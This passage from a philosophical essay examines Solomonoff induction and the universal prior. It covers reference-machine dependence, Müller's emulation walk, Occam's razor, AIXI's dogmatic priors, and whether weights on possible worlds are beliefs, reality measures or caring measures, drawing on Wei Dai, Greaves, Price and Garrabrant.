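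One proposal is to fix a reference machine and accept only machines that it can imitate with a short translator, perhaps also requiring that they can imitate it with a short translator. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. The test is also too lenient. The machine that favours world B needs ten zeros to imitate U, and U needs only a description of "ten ones, then zeros" and a few further instructions to imitate that machine. Both translators are short, although the two machines' predictions for day 11 disagree completely.

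Even serious candidates for a reference machine differ. In the post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai asks what the free choice of machine implies about complexity. One commenter wonders how many bits a Turing machine needs to predict with Maxwell's equations, which involve continuous fields. The commenter suspects that every language is biased towards some theories, such as those about minds for English and those about discrete grids of cells for Turing machines.

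Müller tried to do without a reference machine. He proposed that unnatural machines should be hard for other machines to emulate. In his example, the unnatural machine can emulate the ordinary one after a single bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate the unnatural one.

He turns this into a random walk among universal machines. The walk can start at any universal machine, and each step feeds the current machine one bit. After reading that bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would treat its entire input, so the walk moves to that other machine. If both possible bits lead to universal machines, a fair coin picks one, and if only one of them does, the walk goes there. The walk gets from the contrived machine to the ordinary one in a single step, but it returns only if about a million coin tosses produce the right description.

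If each machine had a stable long-run share of the walk's time, these shares (a *stationary distribution*) would be a natural prior over machines. The starting point wouldn't matter, and averaging the universal priors of all machines, weighted by these shares, would give a prior over data that depends on no particular machine.

Müller proves that there is no stationary distribution over all machines. He constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which each emulates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. If the chance of leaving the chain is 1/4 at the first machine, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the walk has a probability of about 0.58 of staying on the chain forever, so it may never return to any machine it has visited. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine in it mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

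A second argument against a stationary distribution has wider consequences. Suppose we swap two possible outputs on every machine, for example the random string s and a string of a million zeros. Machine C emulates machine D after the prefix x if C's output on x followed by y is always the same as D's output on y. Swapping the outputs on both sides leaves this equation true. So an ordinary machine and its renamed version, on which s is simple and a million zeros are complex, have the same pattern of emulation relations with other machines. A stationary distribution would have to give them equal probability. There are infinitely many ways to rename outputs, and equal positive probabilities for infinitely many machines can't add up to 1.

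(The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about words. A thing is *grue* if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. For someone who grew up with this word, "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green" is for us.)

Some restricted sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, and Müller describes a non-trivial one. But if a set works, the set of its renamed twins works equally well, so we still have to choose between sets. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into this ambiguity. This seems right for criteria that depend only on which machines emulate which, and on how long a program they need to do it. Someone could still break the tie by another criterion, such as preferring machines that are easy to build out of physical parts. But that preference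 would rest on what we have learned about physics, and a prior is supposed to come before any evidence.

If Müller is right, Solomonoff's construction doesn't supply a unique prior. An agent can still have a determinate prior, because choosing a machine, for whatever reason, gives it an exact one.

### Occam's razor

People often value Solomonoff's theory because it seems to justify *Occam's razor*, the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. The universal prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and its predictions converge on every computable source, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth.

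Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for simplicity explains the predictor's success. His first reason is that the same priors can arise without any link between weight and program length. Suppose we generate programs with a biased coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten. A program of twenty ones has a probability of 0.12, while a program of five zeros has a probability of 0.00001, so the longer program gets about 12,000 times the weight. Yet Sterkenburg, building on work by Wood and colleagues, had earlier proved that the biased coin and the fair coin lead to exactly the same class of priors, as long as we may use every suitable universal machine.

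Sterkenburg's second reason is that the proof of convergence needs only dominance. Any mixture that gives each computable source a positive weight dominates them all, whether or not simpler sources get more weight. The theory therefore shows only that good prediction calls for a dominant prior, and he finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds.

The error bound is lower for sources with short programs, but only because the definition gives those sources larger weights. For a source with weight w in the mixture, the expected total squared error is at most ½ ln(1/w), however w was chosen. On the machine that favours world B, the bound is therefore lower for B than for the world where the sun always rises. The theorem guarantees that an agent will quickly learn whatever she gave a large weight to. By giving short programs large weights, the construction assumes Occam's razor rather than justifying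 it.

### Two replies that conflict

Even if no machine is the natural one, a defender of the universal prior can reply that the choice stops mattering in the long run. This reply works less well when combined with the standard reply to the objection that nobody can compute the prior. We can see the conflict by setting out the argument in steps.

1. *Different machines give different predictions.* The defender replies that the predictions converge. All universal priors dominate one another, so they agree about which events have probability zero. A theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that two such priors will almost surely come to agree as the evidence accumulates. (Here "almost surely" means with probability 1 according to the priors themselves.)
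2. *No agent can calculate a universal prior.* The defender replies that an agent can use a computable approximation, for example by stopping every program after a fixed time.
3. *A usable approximation is a computable probability measure.* If it weren't computable, the agent couldn't work out what to bet, and if it weren't a probability measure, someone could sell her a set of bets that lose money whatever happens.
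4. *Every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence.* The diagonal argument produces a sequence on which the measure never gives the next bit more than one half, so its probability for the first n bits is at most 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero.
5. *Different approximations can have different blind spots.* Suppose the first agent's approximation gives probability zero to the sequence D, and the second agent's gives it a small positive probability. The two no longer agree about which events have probability zero, so the theorem in step 1 doesn't apply to them.

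If the data follow D, the second agent becomes practically certain of each next bit, while the first never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. The two never agree, even though they see the same evidence for ever. Nielsen and Stewart have proved that whenever one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two priors drifting towards maximal disagreement.

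If agents should use approximations, the choices of machine and approximation method may matter forever. A defender can instead base the theory's appeal on convergence, but then the theory is about priors that no agent can use.

One solution is to accept only approximations that rule out the same computable worlds. These would converge, but Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid ruling out any computable world in advance.

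Another option is to say that the agent's real prior is the incomputable one and the approximation is only a tool for calculating with it. It is hard to see what would make this true of a physical agent, since all her bets come from calculations she can carry out. Sterkenburg adds a practical difficulty. An agent who has to announce a prediction must at some point stop refining her estimate. If she stops according to a computable rule, her predictions are those of a computable predictor, and she loses the universal guarantee. If she follows no computable rule, it no longer means much to say that she can approximate the prior.

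The universal prior has no simple computable replacement either. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) shows that very powerful computable predictors must be complex.

The dilemma shows only that agreement isn't guaranteed. Two agents will still converge to the true source if both their approximations give it a positive weight, but they can't determine from the theory whether both do.

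### An agent that never finds out

The agents discussed so far only observe. If one of them wrongly expects darkness, she will find out, because the sun rises whatever she believes. But when an agent's actions affect what she observes, a bad prior can keep her from ever getting the evidence against it.

Leike and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent from 2000, which extends Solomonoff's theory to action. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It has a universal prior over how its environment might respond, and it chooses actions to maximise expected future reward. Later rewards count for less, and Leike and Hutter scale the total so that it also lies between 0 and 1.

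They begin with any computable way of acting, such as "always do nothing", and call it π. They then describe an environment ν that behaves exactly as a universal mixture ξ predicts as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 for ever. The new prior mixes the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

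where ε is a small positive number. It is a universal mixture, because adding ν to ξ leaves the result universal. Leike and Hutter call it a *dogmatic prior*.

Suppose ε is 0.01. While the agent does nothing, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so the agent's probabilities stay at 100/101 for ν and 1/101 for ξ. Acting earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected reward is at most 1/101, or just under 0.01. The agent will therefore keep doing nothing as long as the expected reward of doing nothing stays above 0.01, however much it could really gain by acting.

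The dogmatic agent's predictions may still be excellent. Like any AIXI agent's, its estimate of how much reward its own behaviour will bring converges to the truth. But this guarantee covers only the actions it actually takes. It doesn't cover the agent's false belief that acting differently would lead to hell, because the agent never acts differently.

Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right, the agent sticks to it and earns an average of 1/3, less than it would by guessing at random. This does not happen if the agent cares only about the next reward, because the threat of endless punishment does not affect its choice.

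For an agent with a fixed finite lifetime, a universal prior can make every action look equally good. Suppose the lifetime is m steps, with two possible actions at each step. The machine that defines this prior first reads m random bits and uses them to decide at which steps to swap the two actions. Each swap has probability one half, so the environment receives a random series of actions whatever the agent does. All policies then have the same expected reward, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

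Leike and Hutter suggest that these machines should count as unnatural, and they hope the examples will guide the search for better ones. But requiring short translators wouldn't exclude all of them. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs 7 extra bits to imitate the original one. The translator in the other direction has to describe π and ε, plus a fixed overhead, and a policy π such as "always do nothing" has a very short description.

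A different remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter cite BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average performance approaches the best possible on every universal machine. To do this, it must try actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. This standard of performance is also questionable, since an agent can meet it by walking into a trap and then behaving as well as possible there.

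### Worlds that no program generates

The choice of machine determines how the prior divides weight among computable worlds. Solomonoff's theory excludes uncomputable worlds before any machine is chosen, and that exclusion is also a choice.

Matolcsi illustrates this with a case he credits to Wei Dai. Suppose an advanced alien civilisation that has proved trustworthy and benevolent tells us it has a *halting oracle*, a device that can correctly determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. A universe that contains such a device isn't computable, so the universal prior gives it zero weight, and no evidence can raise a weight of zero. It seems unreasonable to be so certain that the aliens are wrong.

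Wei Dai's own post considers a more powerful device, which decides the truth of every statement in a second-order logic, a language rich enough to talk about arbitrary sets. He supposes that we have already widened Solomonoff's theory to cover everything this logic can describe. Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong formal system can't define its own truth. The claim that the device works therefore has no finite description in the logic, so the widened prior gives it zero weight too, whereas we would give it a small positive weight.

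Wei Dai adds an argument that applies to any exact prior P. If N is an absurdly small number with a short name, then "the first object to which P gives a probability below N" is a short description of an object. A prior that truly favoured simplicity shouldn't give that object such a low probability, but P does. One reader objects that the phrase isn't a description in Solomonoff's sense, because nobody can use it to compute the object. Dai replies by asking how we can be sure that nobody could use incomputable physics to build a machine that finds the object and shows it to us.

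An agent who used M would predict the device's answers very well, while remaining certain that it isn't an oracle. If we number all programs and let the data be the device's answers for program 1, program 2 and so on, no algorithm can generate the whole sequence, but the first million answers have a short description. They can be computed from the number of those million programs that eventually stop, which takes at most 20 bits to specify. An algorithm given this number can run all the programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. So M's total log loss on a million correct answers is only a few dozen bits plus a constant.

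Wei Dai asks in the same post whether Solomonoff's theory might be "good enough" in the sense that an AI approximating it would do as well as any other agent we could build, without having what we would consider correct beliefs. M does seem good enough for bets on the next answer. It isn't good enough if the agent cares about things she will never observe, as with the shipment to the distant planet, and if some of those things exist only in incomputable worlds.

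Sterkenburg treats computability as an inductive assumption like any other. It is very general, but it still restricts what the world may be like. Calling it universal would mean holding that nature produces only computable data, a claim he considers hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knows, nature isn't "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

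One could extend the prior to every world that a program with a halting oracle can generate, which would give the aliens' claim a positive weight. But such a program still can't decide which programs with halting oracles halt, so if a second group of aliens claimed to own a device that could, the extended prior would give their claim zero weight.

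## What the weights on possible worlds could mean

An agent who adopts the universal prior has to pick a universal machine, and nothing seems to make one machine the right one. How much this matters depends on what the weights represent. Suppose her machine gives a weight of 0.1 to a world where the sun stops rising on day 11. If the weight is her degree of belief that this will happen, that belief is arbitrary, but if it measures how much she cares about what happens in that world, she may only have an unusual preference.

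### Wei Dai's four readings

Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) lists four interpretations of the weights that he has considered or held, along with the problems he finds in each.

- *Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.* Dai takes this to be the mainstream view. But it seems arbitrary that one world gets to be real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky to be alive. We also know nothing about the process that made one world real, so we have no basis for choosing the weights.
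- *All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.* Before I have observed anything, I seem to have no reason to favour one world over another, but the weights can't all be equal.
- *Worlds are real to different degrees, and the weights measure how real each one is.* This is the reality measure, which some people call "reality fluid". It seems arbitrary which worlds get more of it, and we know nothing about the process that distributes it.
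- *All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much I care about each.* This is the caring measure. It seems arbitrary to care more about some worlds than others, though perhaps people are allowed to have arbitrary values. Dai also describes this less favourably, as adding one more hard problem to the pile called "values", where it may never get solved.

The caring reading sounds less strange given that an agent multiplies the weights by utilities. On this reading, the agent offered the bet on day 11 is sure that worlds A and B both exist and that each contains someone in her position. Accepting would make the person in A better off by 1 unit and the person in B worse off by 20. She cares only nine times as much about what happens in A as in B, so she refuses. An agent who treats the weights as beliefs does the same calculation, so it isn't obvious that we could ever use an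 agent's choices to tell the two readings apart.

Dai thinks the main problem with all four readings is arbitrariness. He argues that a prior should represent total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. A universal prior, for example, contains information about which machine the agent used, and he asks where that information came from. He doesn't think it is enough to answer that evolution built useful information into our genes. We can trust our inborn weights, he argues, only to the extent that evolution approximates Bayesian updating, and in that case evolution needed a prior too.

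He leans towards the caring reading because arbitrariness is least of a problem for it. He adds that it fits well with updateless choice, where an agent uses its original prior to pick a whole policy. He assumes that arbitrary beliefs are worse than arbitrary values. Subjective Bayesians would deny this, since they can accept that the choice of machine is arbitrary and still treat the weights as beliefs.

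One reader of the post asked why, if the weights are up to us, we shouldn't put all of them on worlds where everything turns out as we wish. Dai answered that you presumably care about other worlds too, and want to make decisions that improve them. He compared the proposal to changing your utility function so that everything has infinite utility. He also asked whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if you were given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, he suggested, you already care more about some worlds than others.

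This answer assumes that people have weights before they start choosing them. In the same discussion, Dai says that humans don't have well-defined preferences and that arguments can change the ones they think they have. If weights on worlds are preferences, people may not have exact weights either. The caring reading makes it less plausible that one prior is correct for all agents, but it doesn't follow that each agent has a determinate prior of its own.

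### Caring about every branch

Philosophers of physics had already developed a caring measure for a different problem. In quantum mechanics, a measurement can have several possible outcomes, each with a number called its *amplitude*. Under the *Born rule*, the probability of an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. In Hugh Everett's 1957 interpretation, all the outcomes happen. The world splits into *branches*, each containing a successor of the person who made the measurement.

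Someone who believes this and knows the quantum state already knows what will happen, so it is unclear what a probability of 30 percent could measure. Saunders (2021) reports in *The Everett Interpretation* that some of Everett's defenders think there are no physical chances. On their view, probability exists only in such things as the preferences of rational agents, or as a "caring measure" over branches.

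Greaves (2003) defends a view of this kind in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. She starts from Derek Parfit's account of survival, on which caring about your own future means caring about later people who resemble you and whose existence depends on yours in the right way. Normally there is one such person at a time, but after a split there are several, and you have the same reason to care about each.

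In her example, you have to decide whether to sign a form before someone measures the spin of a particle. If you sign, your successor who sees "up" has to eat olives, which you hate, and your successor who sees "down" gets chocolate. If you don't sign, neither gets anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1 and olives −1, and you give the "down" successor a weight of 0.7 and the "up" successor 0.3. Then signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so you sign. The weights express how much you care about each successor, since you aren't uncertain about anything.

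Greaves relies on Leonard Savage's *representation theorem* to get exact weights from preferences. Savage describes a decision in terms of *states* that the agent is uncertain about, such as rain, and *consequences* that she cares about, such as getting wet. An *act* assigns a consequence to every state. The theorem derives her probabilities from her preferences among acts.

1. Offer her a choice between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if a coin lands heads. If she prefers the first, rain is the more probable of the two for her.
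2. Require her preferences to satisfy certain axioms. For example, if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she must prefer X to Z. If one act gives a consequence at least as good as another's in every state, she must like it at least as much.
3. Savage proves that exactly one probability measure then fits her preferences, together with a utility function whose zero and unit are free. She prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

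Greaves replaces the states with branches, so an act assigns a consequence to each branch. The mathematics stays the same because the agent's many actual successors take the place of her many possible ones. The measure in step 3 is now how much she cares about each branch.

Savage's theorem gives each agent a determinate measure, but different agents can have different ones. David Deutsch and David Wallace wanted a measure that every rational agent must share. Besides the usual axioms, they assume that an agent's preferences concern physical situations, not the mathematical descriptions of them, an assumption Greaves finds obvious. They also assume *Measurement Neutrality*, which says that a rational agent doesn't care how a quantity is measured, as long as the quantity, the initial state and the payoffs are the same. They prove from these assumptions that a rational agent must weight branches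 by their squared amplitudes.

Suppose the squared amplitudes are 1/3 for "up" and 2/3 for "down". In a simplified picture, a direct measurement produces one branch for each outcome. Linking the particle to a second system first produces three branches with equal amplitudes, one with "up" and two with "down". By a symmetry argument, the three branches should get equal weight, so "up" gets 1/3 and "down" gets 2/3. Measurement Neutrality then extends these weights to the direct measurement.

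Greaves argues that Measurement Neutrality becomes less plausible on her own reading. If you are only uncertain about a device's result, ignoring how the device works seems harmless, but if you care about your successors, you might also care how many of them get each result. An agent who cares equally about every successor would give "up" a weight of 1/2 in the direct measurement and 1/3 in the indirect one. Greaves says that insisting on Measurement Neutrality against this agent begs the question.

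Her own objection to this agent is that the number of branches isn't well defined. Slightly different ways of dividing up the same quantum state give very different numbers of branches, although the total weight of each outcome hardly changes. She concludes that we should accept the squared-amplitude weights more or less as a basic principle of rationality, and that the lack of sensible alternatives gives this some support.

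Savage's theorem still applies to Dai's possible worlds if an agent's preferences about what happens in different worlds satisfy the axioms. But separate possible worlds have no amplitudes, so Deutsch and Wallace's argument can't pick out one correct set of weights for them.

### Weights as degrees of reality

The best-known theory of a reality measure is UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"). Dai came up with it in the late 1990s and has since rejected it. UDASSA applies the universal prior to moments of experience, treating each moment as a bit string. An agent should expect to find herself having each experience in proportion to its weight. Some supporters add that all these experiences exist as mathematical objects and that each one's weight is how much reality it has.

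Supporters usually assume that the shortest programs for an experience have two parts, one that simulates a world and one that finds the observer in it. This assumption is open to question, as is any guess about which observers are easiest to find. If the assumption holds, exact copies of a person can have different weights. Suppose an experimenter makes two copies of a woman with identical experiences, and the program needs 20 bits to find the first copy and 23 to find the second. The first copy then has 2³, or eight, times the weight of the second, so each of them should be 8/9 sure that she is the first.

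The experimenter now offers each copy a bet that wins $1 if she is the first copy and loses $4 if she is the second. The expected gain is 8/9 × $1 − 1/9 × $4, or about 44 cents, so both accept. Each time the experimenter does this, the first copy wins $1 and the second loses $4.

A supporter can reply that the second copy is less real, so her loss matters less. But the two women are physically identical and, on most theories of the mind, equally conscious, so it is hard to see what would make the first more real. Greaves rejects a similar idea about branches. She is willing to say there is less of a low-weight successor, but not that the successor is less real, because "being real is an all-or-nothing affair".

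Unequal weights have an advantage if there are infinitely many copies, since equal shares are then impossible. One can also treat the weights as a measure of how much the agent cares about each copy, so that it cares eight times as much about the first. This avoids saying that some copies are more real than others, but it requires a defence of caring more about people whom a shorter program can find.

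If worlds really did have different amounts of reality, there would presumably be a unique correct prior, the one that matched those amounts. On UDASSA, this would mean that some universal machines match reality better than others. Müller's search for a natural machine does not show which ones, and an agent without evidence has no way to find out.

### Heretic

The philosopher Huw Price doubts that anything could make one caring measure better than another. In *Probability in the Everett World*, he imagines an agent called Heretic, who agrees that a particle has equal amplitudes for "up" and "down" but gives the two branches weights of 1/3 and 2/3. She gets her weights by always applying the same fixed transformation to the quantum state and then applying the Born rule to the transformed state. Her weights are coherent, so nobody can sell her a set of bets that leaves her worse off in every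 branch.

Wallace's argument seems to show that Heretic is irrational. Game 1 pays a reward if the spin is "up", and Game 2 pays the same reward if it is "down". Heretic prefers Game 2. But if someone erases the record of the spin afterwards, both games lead to the same physical state, with the reward in one branch and no reward in another, so it seems irrational to prefer one game to the other.

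Price replies that Heretic has no reason to be persuaded, because she weights the route to the reward through "down" twice as heavily. He also thinks Wallace's principle proves too much. Once a game is over, winning and losing belong to the same overall state, so an agent who considered only that state would be indifferent between them.

If only one history were real, we could hope to refute Heretic by counting results. In Everett's picture, every sequence of results occurs in some branch, including some that fit her weights. Price therefore asks what it would mean for the squared-amplitude weights to be correct. He puts the same question to Greaves, who accepts those weights as a basic principle.

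Greaves borrows a reply from David Papineau, who argued that ordinary probability is no better off. People want good results, not merely probable ones, and philosophers haven't agreed on why we should choose by objective probabilities. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, rejects the comparison. He thinks of probabilities as a map for people who must act without knowing everything that matters. A thirsty person needs no further reason to use a map that shows where to find drinking water. An agent who knows all the branches isn't missing any information, so it isn't clear why she would need such a map.

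Price adds that if every branch is real, agents can also have preferences about how the outcomes in different branches compare. Suppose you would like both your successors to get chocolate, but if one has to go without, you would rather the other did too. Whether chocolate is good for one successor then depends on what the other gets. Weights and utilities that score each branch separately can't represent this preference. If only one outcome were real, nobody would be left out, so the preference would make little sense. Greaves would say that the preference violates the axioms of decision theory, but Price argues that those axioms lose some of their appeal once every branch is real.

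I think Heretic is a serious problem for the claim that rationality requires the squared-amplitude weights. She is less of a problem for Dai, who can say that she has different values and hasn't made a mistake. He would have to say the same about someone who cares only about worlds where her lottery ticket wins. The chocolate example is harder for him, because an agent who cares about how worlds compare with one another may not have a caring measure at all, let alone a determinate one.

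### What should the agent expect to see?

An agent who knows exactly how much she cares about each branch may still want to know what she is about to experience. A reader raised this objection in the discussion of Dai's post, pointing out that wishing for $1,000 to appear in your bank account doesn't work, and that you experience the failure. Another reader asked whether the caring interpretation means giving up the idea that it matters how often coins have landed heads.

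A caring agent can at least make decisions without an answer. Price points out that decision theory requires agents to care about outcomes but not to experience them. A parent, for example, can bet on a child's future happiness. Even creatures so short-lived that they never saw the results of their decisions could maximise expected utility.

Greaves holds that Alice, who is about to measure a spin, should expect with certainty to see "up" and also expect with certainty to see "down", though no successor will see both. If Alice asks which of the two observers she will become, she wrongly assumes that only one of them is her successor. Greaves compares this to asking exactly where an electron is when it has no exact position.

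Saunders thinks uncertainty is still possible. If a person is a whole history that extends through time, many people share the stretch before the measurement, and none of them knows which history is hers. Alternatively, if Alice closed her eyes during the measurement, there would be two observers afterwards, and neither would know which result was in front of her. Saunders also offers a weaker notion of uncertainty that concerns only behaviour. If one of your successors faces ruin and another doesn't, you can't prepare for just one of them, so you buy insurance, as an uncertain person would.

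Expectations also help us test theories. Price describes a believer in Everett's interpretation who is testing a quantum coin-tosser. The believer sees heads, reasons that tails came up in another branch, and concludes that the overall result is exactly what he predicted. He learns nothing about the weights, however many tosses he records.

Greaves conjectures that caring weights can replace probabilities here. The more Alice cares about the successor who will see "up", the more she should be willing to stake on "up". If she then revises her confidence in a theory by a rule other than Bayes', someone can offer her bets that together lose money in every branch. Greaves admits that this argument fails against an agent who never revises her confidence. Price objects that the argument also assumes Alice has a reason to bet by these weights, which he disputes.

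Price even defends the reasoning of the man with the coin-tosser. In his example, a fair coin decides whether experimenters wake a woman called Beauty on one random day out of five, or on all five days with her memory wiped in between. She wakes and learns that it is Thursday. She was certain to be awake on Thursday if the experimenters were waking her every day, but had only a one in five chance otherwise, so the odds now seem to be five to one in favour of five wakings. By the same reasoning, whatever we observe favours a theory on which everything happens. Greaves takes this as a sign that the reasoning is wrong, while Price suspects that Everett's interpretation is at fault.

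Greaves's answer to Alice also depends on Alice splitting. Worlds A and B have looked the same for ten days, but they were always two worlds, each with its own observer. Both observers are in the position of Alice's successors before they open their eyes, and Greaves agrees that those successors are uncertain about something. Each observer is in one of the two worlds and doesn't know which, so she seems to need beliefs about her location as well as a caring measure.

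Dai suggests that expecting to live in a simple world may be what caring more about simple worlds feels like. This might explain why we have expectations, but it doesn't settle whether the observer in B is mistaken to expect the sun to rise on day 11. A defender of the caring reading could go further and identify the agent with the decision procedure both observers carry out. The procedure runs in both worlds, so it isn't located in just one of them, and the only question left is how much each world matters to it. Anyone who thinks that "I" refers to just one of the two observers will still need a prior over which world she is in, and the choice of universal machine will again affect what she believes.

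## Should an agent care more about simpler worlds?

If the weights on possible worlds measure how much an agent cares about each one, the agent still needs a way to decide which worlds get more weight. In 2014 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant wrote that he cares about worlds in proportion to their simplicity, and that this is enough to reproduce ordinary learning from experience.

### Garrabrant's argument

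In Garrabrant's dialogue *Preferences without Existence*, A tells B about creatures that evolved in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule. The creatures have a civilisation, and one of them has worked out how to destroy it. B hopes they survive. A then says the results are secret, and later that the project has ended and nobody will run the simulation further. B still hopes they survive, because he cares about what follows from the rule whether or not anyone runs it. His hope weakens only when A says the actual rule takes millions of bits to describe.

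The argument behind the dialogue goes roughly as follows.

1. Every mathematically possible world exists. (The physicist Max Tegmark calls this collection the Level IV multiverse.)
2. No world is more real than another.
3. An agent can care about what happens in worlds she will never observe.
4. She cares about worlds in proportion to their simplicity, so each extra bit in a world's shortest description halves its weight.
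5. She chooses the action with the best total effect, after multiplying its effect in each world by that world's weight.
6. So she acts as if simple worlds were more likely, just like someone who treats the universal prior as a set of beliefs.

Suppose world B, where the sun stops rising on day 11, takes ten more bits to describe than world A, where it always rises, so B has 1/1,024 of A's weight. The bet on day 11 gains 1 unit in A and loses 20 in B. In units of A's weight, accepting is worth 1 − 20/1,024, or about 0.98, so the agent accepts. If B took only four more bits, it would have 1/16 of A's weight. Accepting would then be worth 1 − 20/16 = −0.25, and the agent would refuse.

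Garrabrant presents premise 4, the one that needs defending, as a personal preference. He finds an interesting world more beautiful when it grows out of simple beginnings, and he grants that other minds may use other measures.

Several readers thought this was unfair to people who live in complicated worlds. Garrabrant replied that a gap of 20 bits, a factor of about a million, doesn't mean that one person in the simpler worlds counts for more than a million people in the more complicated ones. Both groups of worlds are infinite, and without a measure there is no fact about which group is larger.

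Wei Dai suggested a way to reach the same weights by treating everyone equally. He treats programs as infinite strings of bits and divides care equally among the strings, as coin tosses divide probability. Simple worlds get more care because more strings produce them. Garrabrant gives much the same justification, but adds that he also assigns the measure used to count the copies. The equal division also depends on the choice of universal machine.

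### A voice from the sky

Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, agrees that all possible worlds probably exist equally and also prefers the simpler ones, but disagrees about how fast the weights should fall as complexity increases.

Benya asks you to imagine that everyone awake on Earth hears a bell ring and a voice announce that every possible world exists and that there is no measure on them. If the announcement is true, this does happen in some worlds, but those worlds take longer to describe, because the description has to include the voice as well as the laws of physics.

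You could plan to act as if only some worlds are real until you hear the voice, or see something equally disorderly, and then act as if all worlds are equally real. With Garrabrant's weights, this plan is silly. If the voice adds 100 bits, the worlds that contain it have about 10⁻³⁰ of the weight of the same worlds without it. In the worlds with nearly all the weight, you would never hear anything odd, and you would spend your whole life acting on the wrong hypothesis. Yet the plan seems rather good to Benya.

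The disagreement is easier to see with made-up numbers. Suppose you are 90 percent confident in the hypothesis. Acting on it from the start is worth 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The plan is worth V if the hypothesis is false. If it is true, the plan keeps only a share s of the 1, namely the part that comes from worlds where something disorderly has happened. The plan is better if

$$0.9\,s + 0.1\,V > 0.9$$

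V has to be about 9 if s is one in a thousand or less, but only more than 0.9 if s is 0.9. Benya thinks acting correctly in the worlds with one disorderly event would secure most of the value, so s is large. V might be large too, because if some experiences aren't real, it matters a great deal which ones.

One difficulty is that nobody can give this much weight to every odd event. There are about 10³⁰ ways to fill in 100 bits of exceptions. If each of the resulting worlds counted for nine-tenths as much as the orderly one, together they would outweigh it by about 10³⁰ to one. Benya could make an exception for this particular voice, but would then need a reason for singling it out. Garrabrant replied that he had first reacted as Benya did, but that on reflection he may care about simplicity that much.

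Benya also points out that even if physicists find a very simple theory that fits all their experiments, running that theory from the beginning might not produce us. Imagine a world with the same physics in which somebody intervened long ago so that orchids never evolved. Its physicists would find the same theory and wrongly conclude that it describes their whole world. We can't rule out that we are in their position. Worlds with such exceptions far outnumber worlds without them, so if we count every world equally, an agent who thinks her world is simple is probably mistaken. On the caring view, she should still act as if it is simple, because this is the best policy for the people in the simple world, whom she cares about most.

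One reader objected that most complex worlds don't look simple, so we should be very surprised to see such an orderly one. One can reply, as Garrabrant does in his dialogue, by asking what measure makes our world unlikely. If there is no measure on worlds, the question has no answer. This reply is consistent, but it gives up an advantage claimed by believers in a simplicity prior, who say their theory leads us to expect the order we see.

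### What a finite brain can care about

In a comment on Benya's post, Wei Dai doubted that people like simplicity as such. He thought Solomonoff's original point was that the universal prior isn't too different from whatever the right prior is. Something similar may hold for caring, because a brain contains a finite amount of information and so can't spread its care over infinitely many worlds in a way that differs too much from some universal prior.

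Dominance makes this more exact. Suppose a program of K(w) bits can compute an agent's weights, and the weights add up to 1. At most a thousand worlds can have a weight of a thousandth or more, so anyone who has the weights can pick out one of those worlds with about ten more bits. A world with a large weight therefore has a fairly short description. If K(x) is the length of the shortest description of world x, and w(x) is the agent's weight for it, then up to a constant factor

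$$w(x) \le 2^{K(w)-K(x)}$$

If the agent's weights take 1,000 bits to describe, a world that takes 1,050 bits can have a weight of at most about 2⁻⁵⁰. So every such agent must neglect nearly all extremely complex worlds.

But this limit is very loose. It doesn't constrain the weights of worlds that take fewer than 1,000 bits, and a human brain holds far more than that. A person could care most about worlds with a voice from the sky and still be well within the limit. The inequality also sets no minimum weight, so an agent can give a simple world no weight at all.

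Dai claimed only that an agent with a universal prior looks "sort of reasonable" to us even though, from our perspective, she has the wrong values. He warned against treating Solomonoff induction as a standard for how much we should care about each world. He thought we would first have to understand what it means to say that a person has, or should have, certain values.

### Caring only about the worlds where you win

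Garrabrant faced the same objection as Dai, that people could choose whichever weights suit their wishes. One reader asked him why he hadn't walked into a casino and cared really hard about winning.

Another reader answered on Garrabrant's behalf, and he agreed with the answer. Caring about winning means preferring winning to losing, which everyone in the casino already does. Changing your weights to match would mean no longer caring what happens in the worlds where you lose, even though you would still lose in them and someone there would still have to live with the result.

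Suppose a ticket costs 1 unit and pays 1,000,000 units in worlds that hold one ten-millionth of the agent's present weight. Buying it is worth 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 units to her, so she doesn't. If she changed her weights to count only the winning worlds, she would buy it. But she has to use her present weights to decide whether to make that change, and by those weights the resulting purchase is still worth −0.9. Garrabrant gave a similar reply, comparing the question to asking why people don't change their values so that whatever is true satisfies them.

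Like Dai's answer, this assumes that the agent already has sensible weights.

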